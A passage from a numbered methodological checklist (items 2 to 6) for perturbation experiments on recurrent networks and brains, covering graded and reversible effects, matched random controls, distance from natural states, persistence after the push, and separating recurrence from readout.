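2. Graded and reversible effects. Larger pushes should have larger effects, opposite pushes should have opposite effects, and moving the coordinate back should restore the behaviour. If the network has two attractors, the prediction should instead specify a threshold, and reversing the choice may take a push across the boundary in the other direction.
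3. Matched off-manifold and random controls. These should have the same length as the test push, and the comparison should include other natural moves, because random pushes are easy to beat. If the experimenter trained a mapping, the same training should fail on an untrained network and for a concept that the network has no reason to use.
4. A check on distance from natural states. This should cover the states that follow the push as well as the altered state itself, and combinations of units as well as individual ranges. A small distance is not proof that the network used its normal route. In a brain, experimenters can check only the neurons they record.
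5. Persistence after the push ends. A change to a remembered location should last until new input updates it, while a change to a speed signal may fade quickly, so the experimenter should predict how long the effect will last. An effect that disappears with the push may have come directly from the output.
6. Separate tests of recurrence and readout. In an artificial network, a split clamp can show whether the coordinate affects behaviour through the output layers, through later states, or both. Brain experiments can't yet separate the two this cleanly, so claims about the route should be correspondingly weaker.
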